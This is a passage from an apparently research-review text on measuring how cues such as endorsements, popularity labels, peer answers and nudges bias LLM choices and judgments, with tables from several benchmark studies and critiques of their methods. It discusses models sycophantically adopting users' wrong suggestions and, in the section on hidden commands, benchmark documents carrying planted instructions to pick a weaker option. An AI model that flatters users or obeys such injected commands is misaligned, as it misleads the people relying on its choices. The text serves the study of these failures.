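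When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, harmful revisions rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, beneficial revisions rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. The baseline exaggerates this difference because the right answer already had the most votes, so changing to six right peers is a smaller step than changing to six wrong ones. The questions a model first gets wrong are also probably harder. The pattern does not hold for every model. Qwen 2.5 7B adopted the unanimous answer almost every time, whether it was wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%).

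They also gave some peers titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, revisions towards their answer rose by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. This rise cannot be attributed to the titles alone, because the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so each extra titled peer also added a vote for the titled peers' answer. In the baseline condition, where the votes stayed the same, adding one title raised harmful revisions by 5.0 points and lowered beneficial ones by 2.3.

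A model can't be expected to identify which peers are right when they give no reasons, but it can revise an answer less readily when the answer has good grounds. Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer cut both harmful revisions under six wrong peers (from 63.9% to 41.2%) and beneficial revisions under six right peers (from 52.7% to 33.4%), so it did not produce this selectivity.

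### Training a model to ignore cues

The same trade-off appears when developers train models to resist cues. Consistency training turns the definition of contextual bias into a training goal by teaching the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would without one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. Both start from a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped version that adds a line such as "I like answer A".

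One method trains the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt that it gave to the clean one. The other uses activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. Training reduces the squared distance between the activations for the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations for the clean one, over the text after the cue that both prompts share. Neither method needs an answer key, because the training targets come from the model itself.

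Both methods made Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, without making them less accurate on ordinary questions. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, later trained the model on its own fresh answers to the wrapped prompts. Adoption of wrong suggestions fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the output method. Every suggestion in both studies' sycophancy tests was wrong, so the results cannot show whether the models had learned to judge suggestions or only to disregard them.

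Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran the missing test. They trained two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four methods. Two were the output and activation methods. The third matches attention, which is how much weight the model gives each part of the text as it reads. The fourth rewards the model for naming the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it. All four used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each with a suggested answer placed before it.

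They then took questions that a model got wrong without a cue both before and after training, and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The middle columns of the table show how often the model gave the suggested answer. The last two columns come from a separate test, on questions the model got right without a cue, and show how much of its tendency to follow wrong suggestions the training removed when the suggestion was at the start or the end of the prompt.

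| Model and method | Followed right cue, before → after | Followed wrong cue, before → after | Removed, cue at start | Removed, cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 95.1% | 18.0% |
| Gemma, activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, attention | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 91.2% | 2.5% |
| Gemma, rates | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 92.4% | 38.2% |
| Llama, output | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
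| Llama, activations | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| Llama, attention | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| Llama, rates | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

Every method reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues did not plan the comparison on identical questions in advance, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct suggestions less, and this happened in every training run.

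The effect also depended heavily on the suggestion's position. In training, the suggestion came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, after the answer options, most of the resistance disappeared, and Llama trained with the output method followed wrong suggestions more often than before training. Rate matching held up best in Llama. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on about half of all questions, which made it look resistant to suggestions of A, B or C. Corrected for this, rate matching reduced how often Gemma followed wrong suggestions at the end of the prompt by only 10%.

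Tests of the models' internal components fit this account. Attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another, and earlier work had found a few that transmit cues to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they take without a cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The trained models still used the same heads to transmit cues, and training had mostly weakened the signal those heads carried.

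The training targets take no account of whether the suggestion is right, which may be why the models did not become selective. On 144 of the 239 questions where the suggestion was right, Gemma's own clean answer was wrong, so the output method trained it to reject a correct suggestion. Two variants changed the targets to address this. One drew them as if the suggestion were right with a set probability, such as 80%, and the other used the answer key to correct the target whenever the suggestion was right. Neither made the models selective, and for the most part they also weakened resistance to wrong suggestions.

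Calling this a failure is in tension with how Gupta and colleagues define a cue, as text that gives no valid evidence for the answer it names. Under that definition, ignoring a cue is correct even when the answer it names is right. Their training data support ignoring cues, since only 20% of the suggestions were right, while a random guess among four options would be right 25% of the time. The two models were also small by current standards and answered with only a letter, without written reasoning. Still, the experiment establishes that these methods teach a model to reject cues rather than assess them, which is a loss wherever cues carry information.

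### Tests that contain only misleading cues

A benchmark that includes only misleading cues can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose a source is right on 80 of 100 questions. A model that always follows the source scores 80, and one that ignores it scores 70. On a test made up of only the 20 questions where the source is wrong, the model that follows it scores 0 and the other scores about 14. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, whose cues never favor the best option, a model that disregarded every cue would get a perfect score for robustness.

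In the recruitment task, a model would deserve that score if the employer cares only about the three criteria. For an agent with an open request, the score could hide a serious weakness. Shapira and colleagues found that the models that adopted a user's suggestions least also tended to use helpful information least. Prompts and other measures against sycophancy showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two tendencies among open-weight models. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when a user pushes back on an answer, with or without genuine evidence. Conceding with evidence and conceding without it relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which may be why methods that suppress one often suppress the other.

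A model can learn to separate a source's reliability from its prestige, at least in narrow settings. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trained a model on pairs of better and worse responses to sources whose reliability was stated in the prompt. The model learned to require a more reliable source when its own answer was more probable, and to follow the stated reliability over the source's prestige. Its decisions were right 84% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained to imitate the same target answers. The skill carried over to reliability written as a percentage but not to reliability written as a count of successes.

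Gupta and colleagues recommend testing both right and wrong cues on the same questions, and moving the cues around the prompt. The equivalent in choice tasks is to put the cue on the better option and then on the worse one. *Resist and Update* (2026) goes further by varying the truth of a claim independently of its source's reliability. It scores the model by what the source's reliability supports, so the model should move towards a false claim from a source described in the prompt as reliable, and resist a true claim from one described as unreliable.

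## Adding a feature without changing the option

Comparing the clean and cued conditions requires adding the cue to the option, which is hard to do without changing anything else. Writing "recommended by the CEO" in Lind's file makes the file longer, and a model asked to work the line into the text may also improve the prose. Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment because it combines the feature under test with the words that express it, and either could change the model's choice.

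### Fixed phrases and rewrites

Tang and colleagues wrote five to eight wordings per cue for the fixed phrases they appended to options. They produced the rewrites with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they did not test, so no tested model judged its own writing. The table gives examples of the phrases and the rewrites.

| Task | Fixed phrase | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a paper | An affiliation with Google DeepMind or MIT | The text claims an "unprecedented paradigm shift" |
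| Choosing a product | "Flash Sale: 90% OFF" | The text credits the product to an invented "super brand" |
| Choosing an applicant | A competing offer from Google | The résumé includes a recommendation from the CEO |

Adding a fixed phrase leaves the rest of the option unchanged, so readers can see what changed. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used fixed text for four of the seven cues it tested on judges. One was a label that credited the answer to GPT-4 or to the much older GPT-2.

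The drawback is that a pasted phrase can look out of place. A model that recognizes it as foreign may ignore it, so the test would understate the model's bias. Tang and colleagues give this as a reason for using rewrites too. But fixed phrases are not always easier to spot. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to look for bias in judging prompts, it identified every fixed sentence about majority opinion. But it identified only 46% of the fixed labels that gave an author's identity, compared with 96% of emotional rewrites and 90% of lengthened answers.

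Rewrites usually read more naturally, but they can change an answer's length, tone or facts, so they only roughly preserve its quality. In one example from Ye and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a formal answer over a chatty one. When the formal answer was rewritten to sound angry, Claude chose the chatty one instead, and its explanation was that the angry tone might put some users off. That is a reasonable objection if the judge is supposed to reward helpfulness.

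The wider results fit this reading. The six judges kept their verdicts in 24% to 64% of cases when the better answer was rewritten in an angry tone, and in 92% to 99% when the worse answer was. This pattern could come from an irrational dislike of anger or from the rewrite making the answer worse.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) limits the problem by rewriting answers only when a cue concerns their style. It puts the majority-opinion cue in the surrounding text, which leaves both answers unchanged.

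### Rewriting twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to remove some of a rewrite's side effects. They studied reward models, which give responses numerical scores that developers use to train other models. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, even though they had told it to change only one attribute. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore measure the combined effect of the attribute and the corrections.

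Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, to take the attribute out again, and to compare the two rewrites. Both should then have the corrected spelling. Suppose a model scores Lind's résumé out of 10, with these invented results:

| Version | CEO's recommendation | Prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Untidy | 6.0 |
| First rewrite | Yes | Tidy | 7.5 |
| Second rewrite | No | Tidy | 7.0 |

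The recommendation adds 0.5 points, which is the difference between the two rewrites. The original and the first rewrite differ by 1.5 points, but 1.0 of that comes from the tidier prose.

In symbols, let *R* be the score and Re(*y*, *w*) a rewrite of text *y* that has the attribute if *w* = 1 and lacks it if *w* = 0. For a text that starts without the attribute, the estimated effect is

*R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

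If a text already has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then restores it. Averaging over many texts gives the attribute's overall effect.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. It scored −5.6 after a rewrite made it start with a consonant, and still −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the vowel. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, would attribute a loss of 2.0 points to the vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, correctly shows no effect. As they added more typos across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

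The errors cancel only under certain conditions. First, the side effects must be the same whether the rewriter adds or removes the feature. Suppose the rewriter adds a sentence of praise worth 0.4 points whenever it adds a recommendation, and deletes that praise whenever it deletes the recommendation. The first rewrite of Lind's résumé would then score 7.9 and the second 7.0, so the estimated effect of the recommendation would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

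Rewriting may work better for adding an attribute than for removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5 mini graded ordinary rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for quality when they added an attribute and 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided rewriting method narrowed the gap to 9.60 against 9.32. If a poor removal leaves part of the attribute behind, the double rewrite will understate the attribute's effect.

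The score must also be a sum of two parts, one for the side effects and one for everything else. Suppose the recommendation is worth 0.5 points in a tidy résumé but only 0.1 in an untidy one, perhaps because careless writing makes it less believable. The method would give 0.5, which is correct for the tidied résumé but not for the one Lind submitted.

This second condition is hard to meet when a model makes a choice instead of giving a score. If tidier prose makes Lind a serious contender, the recommendation is more likely to change the decision. Double rewriting is still useful because the clean condition can contain the second rewrite and the cued condition the first. Tang and colleagues compared each rewritten option with its unedited original, so any polish that Claude added counts towards the cue's effect.

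Some attributes do not suit rewriting. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, they got one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

### An irrelevant sentence of the same length

Fixed phrases also need a control, because they make the option longer. The employer could run a third condition in which Lind's file contains an uninformative line of the same length, such as "file opened on Tuesday". If that line changes the model's choice as much as the CEO's recommendation does, the recommendation's content is probably not the cause.

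Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in *When to Stop Asking*, a study of medical judgments. They showed models two incomplete patient descriptions and asked which one contained enough information to settle a clinical question. Longer descriptions often contain more relevant facts, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the facts from the effect of length.

One question was whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat was at high risk of stroke. The scoring system gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A score of 2 or more means high risk. Patient A is 80 and has heart failure, so A scores at least 2 and is at high risk regardless of the other factors. Patient B has hypertension but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and the description omits age and stroke history.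 B's score could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so B may or may not be at high risk.

The researchers then added a relevant fact to one description without changing which patient's case was settled. For example, if the added fact is that B is 68, B's score could still be 1 or 3, so B's case is still open. In another condition, they added an irrelevant sentence, such as one saying that the patient's mother had osteoarthritis. Both kinds of addition averaged about eight tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

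They made each addition to the open case in one condition and to the settled case in another. Their measure, called attraction, is the error rate when the text is in the open case minus the error rate when it is in the settled one:

attraction = error rate (open case) − error rate (settled case).

A positive value means that the model chose the case more often when it contained the addition, and a negative value means less often. The table shows the results in percentage points for models answering without reasoning.

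| Model | Relevant fact | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +29.2 | −20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +16.7 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +26.7 | −35.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +8.3 | −34.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +14.2 | −19.2 |

The two additions had opposite effects in every model. A study that added only relevant facts would have measured the effects of content and extra text together. If those effects simply add up, the relevant content shifted GPT-5.5's choices toward the option by 50 points, not the measured 29. The control therefore showed that the raw result probably understated the effect of the relevant content.

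The control should also be about as long as the cue, because a much longer or shorter one could give the wrong correction. When the irrelevant text made a description four times as long, Qwen3.5-27B's attraction went from −35.8 to −68.3 points, although GPT-5.5's barely changed.

Adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the sentence's content may also affect the choice. Tang and colleagues even use irrelevant remarks as a cue. Testing several neutral sentences is safer than relying on one. Watanabe and colleagues wrote one neutral sentence per scoring system and asked each model each question once, so their figures for single models are rough, but the agreement across five models is stronger evidence.

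Rewrites need a different matched control because they replace words as well as add them. Yang and colleagues had a model paraphrase the original text, aiming to change the same share of tokens as the edit under test, to within half a percentage point. When no paraphrase came that close, they used the closest one that changed a smaller share, so that an overly heavy paraphrase could not hide a real effect.

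### Hidden commands and false credentials

Two kinds of cue in existing tests are doubtful measures of contextual bias, even when the researchers insert them carefully.

One added feature is a hidden command to select a weaker option, which Tang and colleagues used in all three of their tasks. Obeying it counts as bias under the formal definition, but a model that obeys has mistaken material it was meant to assess for an instruction from its user, a failure known as prompt injection. A model swayed by a CEO's recommendation has understood the task but given one claim too much weight. Training a model to ignore commands in documents might not reduce the effect of such recommendations, so a single average over both kinds of cue is hard to interpret.

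The wording of these commands is another complication, because it can reveal bad news about an applicant or act as an endorsement. Of the six commands used in recruitment, three mention a weakness (gaps in experience, missing requirements or a lack of Python skills), and another gives an internal referral by the CEO as the reason to accept the applicant. Such wording may be one reason why Gemini 3 Pro found the best applicant more often when a rival's file contained a command.

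The other doubtful cue rewrites a weaker applicant to have an MIT degree and a leading role at Google. If that applicant lacked only experience, the invented job could supply it and make them as qualified as the best option.

A cleaner test would keep the degree, subject and years of work the same and change only the name of the university or employer, so that prestige varies while the number of criteria stays fixed.

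Several other phrases in the benchmark have a milder form of this problem. One applicant will accept a salary 20% below the market rate, and another needs no visa sponsorship. Neither fact is among the hiring criteria, but both could matter to an employer. In the paper task, reviewers' ratings define quality, so adding that three senior conference officials recommended the paper as a "must-accept" comes close to stating its rating.

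### Checking the edits

A careful study can run several checks before it attributes a changed choice to the cue:

- **Quality.** People who do not know which version contains the cue score both versions against the stated criteria. Xu and colleagues had people rate their two kinds of prose rewrite, and the rated quality held steady.
- **Facts.** Someone compares the versions for new or missing details. In the study by Watanabe and colleagues, a physician checked that the irrelevant sentences gave no hint about a scored item, for example by naming a diabetes drug.
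- **Strength.** The cue must be noticeable, or any model will look unbiased.
- **Wording.** Several phrasings of each cue, with separate results, show whether one unusual phrase is responsible for the effect.
- **Controls.** A fixed phrase needs a neutral phrase of the same length, and a rewrite needs a second rewrite without the cue.
- **Direction.** Xu and colleagues paired favorable cues with unfavorable ones, such as "92% of reviewers found this helpful" and "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful". The two are almost equally long, so length cannot explain a difference between their effects.
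- **Reversal.** After a second rewrite removes the cue, scores should return to their original level. Reber and colleagues found that they did not, which revealed side effects that reading the texts could easily miss.

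## Setting the quality gap between options

Even a well-made cue will seem to have little effect if the best option is much better than the others. If Lind had no degree, experience or SQL, a capable model would pick Moreau whatever the CEO wrote, and the test would find no bias. But if Lind matched Moreau on all three criteria, either applicant would be an acceptable choice, so the CEO's line could not cause a mistake.

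A wide quality gap can hide the line's effect. Suppose the line lowers the log-odds of picking Moreau by 1.5, whoever the rival is. A model that picks Moreau 80% of the time without the line will do so 47% of the time with it, a drop of 33 points. A model that starts at 99% will fall only to 96%, a drop of about 3 points, even though the change in log-odds is the same.

### Counting criteria

Tang and colleagues therefore wanted a gap that is real but small. Their benchmark, BiasRecBench, sets it with a rule named the ε-bound. The quality score *S*(*o* | *q*) is the number of criteria in request *q* that option *o* satisfies, so Moreau scores 3 and Lind scores 2. Every rival must then meet the condition

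0 < *S*(best | *q*) − *S*(rival | *q*) ≤ ε.

The left side guarantees that a correct answer exists, and the right side stops it from being too obvious. With ε = 1, Lind is an acceptable rival to Moreau, but an applicant who has only the degree is not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote rivals based on the best option and revised them until they met the condition. Each of the three tasks has 200 choices. A typical choice has five options, so a random pick would be right 20% of the time.

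The three tasks apply the rule differently.

| Task | Best option | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Accepted paper with a reviewers' score above 7.0 | Borderline rejects with scores of 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Products | Meets every requirement in the shopper's request | Meet all but one, such as the preferred brand |
| Applicants | Meets all three hiring criteria | Meet exactly two |

The paper task sets the gap with rating thresholds rather than a count of criteria. The thresholds ensure a gap of more than one rating point but don't keep it small, so a paper rated 9 could be paired with one rated 5.

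Reviewers' scores also may not measure quality. They summarize the opinions of a few people, and another panel might rank a paper scored 6.0 above one scored 7.1. Without a cue, the four main models picked the higher-rated paper 85% to 95% of the time, so the scores do reflect something the models can detect. Some of this agreement may arise because the models have already read the reviews, since the papers come from ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes them.

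Counting criteria is more transparent but cruder. It gives every criterion the same weight and allows no partial credit, so an applicant one month short of the required experience scores the same as one with none. An employer could reasonably prefer the applicant who is one month short to a rival who barely meets all three criteria.

The benchmark's own case study shows how this can go wrong. The shopper asks for a "stain steel deep frying pan", and the answer key lists a 12-inch stainless steel pan as the best option. The target, a stainless steel pan sold as a deep frying pan, is 5.5 inches high, has a lid, and seems to fit the request at least as well. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 called both pans excellent and picked the 12-inch one. When the target gained labels such as "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller", the model picked the target, citing both the labels and the pan's features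 for deep frying. The labels probably changed the choice, but the new choice is not clearly worse. Such cases may be a minority, since the models agreed with the product key 84% to 96% of the time in all but one of the clean tests.

Researchers can avoid the dispute by inventing options whose value can be calculated exactly. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) used a game in which models choose among baskets of prizes and spend points to see what is inside. A basket's value is the total points of its prizes. In one version, the game offered the basket with the most prizes as a default. With this default, GPT-4o's average earnings rose from 162.70 to 179.54 points, and people's rose from 160.91 to 174.92. Because the baskets had exact values, the researchers could tell that following the default increased earnings, but this precision required a task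 unlike hiring or shopping.

### Accuracy lost in each task

The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a weaker option gained each cue.

| Task and cue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers: prestigious backing | −32.5 | −38.0 | −10.0 | −17.0 |
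| Papers: popularity | −25.5 | −12.0 | −8.0 | −16.0 |
| Papers: boastful rewrite | 0.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Papers: unrelated remark | −2.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | −8.0 |
| Products: invented "super brand" | −10.0 | −9.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Products: popularity | −24.0 | −28.5 | −19.5 | −18.5 |
| Products: sale or low stock | −2.5 | +0.5 | −18.0 | +0.5 |
| Products: unrelated remark | +5.0 | −3.5 | +7.0 | −1.5 |
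| Applicants: endorsement | −20.5 | −42.0 | −8.5 | −5.5 |
| Applicants: urgency | +6.5 | +7.0 | +4.0 | +8.0 |
| Applicants: famous university and employer | −10.5 | +0.5 | −10.0 | +6.5 |
| Applicants: unrelated remark | −19.5 | −9.0 | −10.5 | −29.0 |

Claims of authority and popularity lowered accuracy most consistently, with drops of 5.5 to 42.0 points in all 20 tests. Moving an option to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points in either direction, and making its description wordier lowered it by at most 6.5 points. The effects of hidden commands varied most, from a loss of 46.0 points to a gain of 27.0.

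The small changes are not reliable enough to interpret. Accuracy without cues is uneven in the product task, as it was in recruitment, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy varies by 22 points. Tang and colleagues describe each figure as an average of three runs, but the figures may come from single runs. Every accuracy in the main tables ends in .0 or .5, whereas averages of three runs over 200 choices should often end in other decimals, such as .2 or .7.

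Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's largest loss on papers is 32.5 points in the text, but its accuracy in the table falls from 95.0% to 57.0%, a loss of 38.0 points. GPT-4o's loss from list position on papers is 8.0 points in the text and 2.0 in the table. For popularity on products, the table lists a loss of 24.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but the accuracies beside it differ by 28.5. The changes above are calculated from the accuracies.

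Unrelated remarks were mostly harmless for papers and products but lowered every model's score by at least 9 points in recruitment. The paper lists the remarks used for academic papers, such as a note that someone wrote the code while volunteering at an animal shelter, but not those used for résumés, so readers cannot judge whether the recruitment remarks were irrelevant. Volunteering, for example, might look like experience on a résumé.

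### Missing one criterion or two

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap matters by repeating the recruitment task with GPT-4o at ε = 1 and ε = 2. Taken literally, ε = 2 still allows rivals who miss only one criterion, but nearly all rivals probably missed two, since accuracy was near 99%. The table shows accuracy with and without each cue.

| Cue | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 85.0% → 61.5% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
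| Unrelated remark | 85.0% → 71.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Famous university and employer | 85.0% → 78.0% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| Wordier description | 85.0% → 78.5% | 99.0% → 98.5% |
| Urgency | 85.0% → 84.0% | 98.5% → 98.0% |
| Place in the list | 85.0% → 85.5% | 99.0% → 99.0% |

Endorsements followed the same pattern. With the wider quality gap, GPT-4o would have appeared almost perfectly robust. Tang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning can hide a bias when one option is clearly better.

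The test doesn't settle whether the wider gap weakened the cues or only made their effect harder to detect. At ε = 1, the unrelated remark lowered the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.81. The same reduction at ε = 2 would lower accuracy from 98.5% to 96.7%, a difference of three or four choices in 200, which is too small to distinguish from chance. If the first four cues in the table had shifted the log-odds as much at ε = 2 as at ε = 1, they would have added about 12 errors in 800 choices. The actual increase was one. This suggests that the wider gap weakened the cues somewhat, but the evidence is thin and comes from one model on one task.

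The loss at ε = 1 is uncertain. GPT-4o's clean accuracy is 85.0% here but 82.0% in the main experiment, while its accuracy with the unrelated remark is 71.5% in both. The remark therefore lowered accuracy by either 13.5 or 10.5 points.

A fixed ε also does not make the task equally hard for every model. Allouah and colleagues measured this by showing agents eight listings that differed in only one respect, with no cue. When one listing had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the others, GPT-4o failed to choose it 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. A random pick would miss it 87.5% of the time. A cue added at that gap would therefore be tested on something close to a tie for GPT-4o but on an obvious choice for Gemini. GPT-4o also missed a 1% discount more than 25% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than 63%, but errors fell markedly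 when the discount was 10%.

To compare models fairly, researchers would therefore need to adjust the quality gap for each model, for instance until the model finds the best option 80% of the time without a cue. If the gap is the same for all models, a more able model may look less biased only because it can more easily tell which option is best.

### Matching products on rating and price

The shopping experiments by Cherep and colleagues removed the differences between the options instead. They used 50 pairs of products and ten cue sentences. Each sentence appeared with one product, then with the other, and a third condition had no cue. This gives 1,500 trials per model at each of three levels of matching:

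- **Loose.** Both products are in the same category, with customer ratings within 10 percentage points of each other and the dearer one costing at most 50% more.
- **Equal ratings.** The ratings are identical, and prices can still differ by up to 50%.
- **Equal ratings and prices.** The pairs are the same as at the second level, but the researchers edited the pages to make the prices equal.

The table shows how many percentage points a cue added to a product's chance of selection. For the two negative sentences, such as "This product cannot be returned", it shows the increase for the other product.

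| Model | Loose | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23.9 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| o4 Mini | 8.5 | 20.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 25.8 | 35.4 |
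| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | −4.0 | 1.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3.7 | 7.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.7 | −8.0 | −5.7 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

The average across the 17 models rises from 14.8 points to 20.2 and then to 32.3. The first increase is hard to interpret because the loose level used different pairs of products, but the last two levels used the same pairs.

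How responsive OpenAI's reasoning model o3 appears to cues depends on how closely the options are matched. On loosely matched pairs, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 77.6 points. When ratings were equal, a lower price raised it by 83.3 points. The cue had much influence only when both were equal. Among the 17 models, o3 was the twelfth most responsive to cues on loosely matched pairs and the sixth most responsive on fully matched ones. Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents follow a hierarchy, considering ratings first, then price, then the cue.

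A small effect on matched pairs doesn't prove that a model is resistant to cues, though. GPT-4.1 Nano shows no effect, but being viewed first raised a product's chance of being chosen by 92.7 percentage points, so a cue could change almost none of its choices.

Whether the options differed seemed to matter more than how much they differed. In a separate set of pairs, even when one product cost twice as much as the other, the price difference had only a modest influence on most agents' choices, and a larger price advantage had little more effect than a smaller one. Narrowing a gap may therefore not bring a test closer to a tie unless the gap is eliminated.

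The matched products may not have been equal, because their descriptions still differed and, as Cherep and colleagues note, customer ratings often track objective measures of quality poorly. Placing each cue on both products in turn cancels out any fixed preference for one of them, but it cannot correct for cues that change what the buyer gets, such as "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and "free shipping". With ratings and prices equal, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" had an estimated effect of 58 points on consumables such as cookies, where a free second item is plainly worth having, and 49 points on durable goods such as mirrors and cameras, where a second one is less useful.

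The human baseline is limited. Thirty people made 50 choices each, all on loosely matched pairs, so their 9.9 points can be compared only with the first column. In that column, eight models responded to the cues more than people did and nine responded less. The effects of rating (5.0 points) and price (9.4 points) on people's choices were not statistically significant, whereas most models responded strongly to both.

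Six of the models also received a sentence about the user. They followed the endorsement almost every time and mostly ignored price and rating when told that the user valued expert recommendations, but mostly chose by price when told that the user was on a tight budget. Adding such a sentence gives a loosely matched pair of products a correct answer.

A newer experiment, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), makes the options equal on average. Its agents shop in a simulated grocery store with two products in each of six categories. The products in a category can differ, but each is the target of the nudge half the time, so preferences for particular products cancel out. Agents chose the target 86% to 92% of the time when the store had preselected it, and 96% to 98% when a label claimed it had the highest customer satisfaction in its category.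 *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) reuses this setup for models that output a decision without writing text.

Researchers who study LLM judges cannot make two answers equal in quality by editing them, as they can with two prices. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) averages the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and treats two answers as equal if their averages differ by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. This equality rests on the scores of two models, so a third judge that prefers one of the answers may be responding to a real difference in quality.

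### Interchangeable software tools

Agents often have to choose among outside tools that do the same job, such as weather services from different providers. For *BiasBusters* (2025), Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues built ten groups of five such tools and wrote 100 requests per group that any tool in the group could handle. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once.

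Their standard is an even split. If *P*ᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool *i* and *K* is the number of tools, the bias is

δ = ½ (|*P*₁ − 1/*K*| + … + |*P*ₖ − 1/*K*|).

δ is the share of choices that would have to move to make the split even. If one tool gets 60% and the other four get 10% each, δ is ½ (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. The researchers calculate one δ for the tools and another for the list positions, then average the two.

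For the tools, δ ranged from 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.370 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For list position, it ranged from 0.168 for Qwen3 235B to 0.504 for DeepSeek. The combined figures run from 0.249 to 0.377, but even a model that always picked the first tool would score only 0.4 overall, with 0.8 for position and 0 for the tools. A model that always picked the same provider would also score 0.4. The separate figures are more useful, especially since shuffling the list can fix a position bias but not a preference for one provider.

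The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the wording of the request, but a regression on seven features, including description length and promotional wording, explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity. Familiarity also played a part, as further training of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with one tool's details raised that tool's share from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give.

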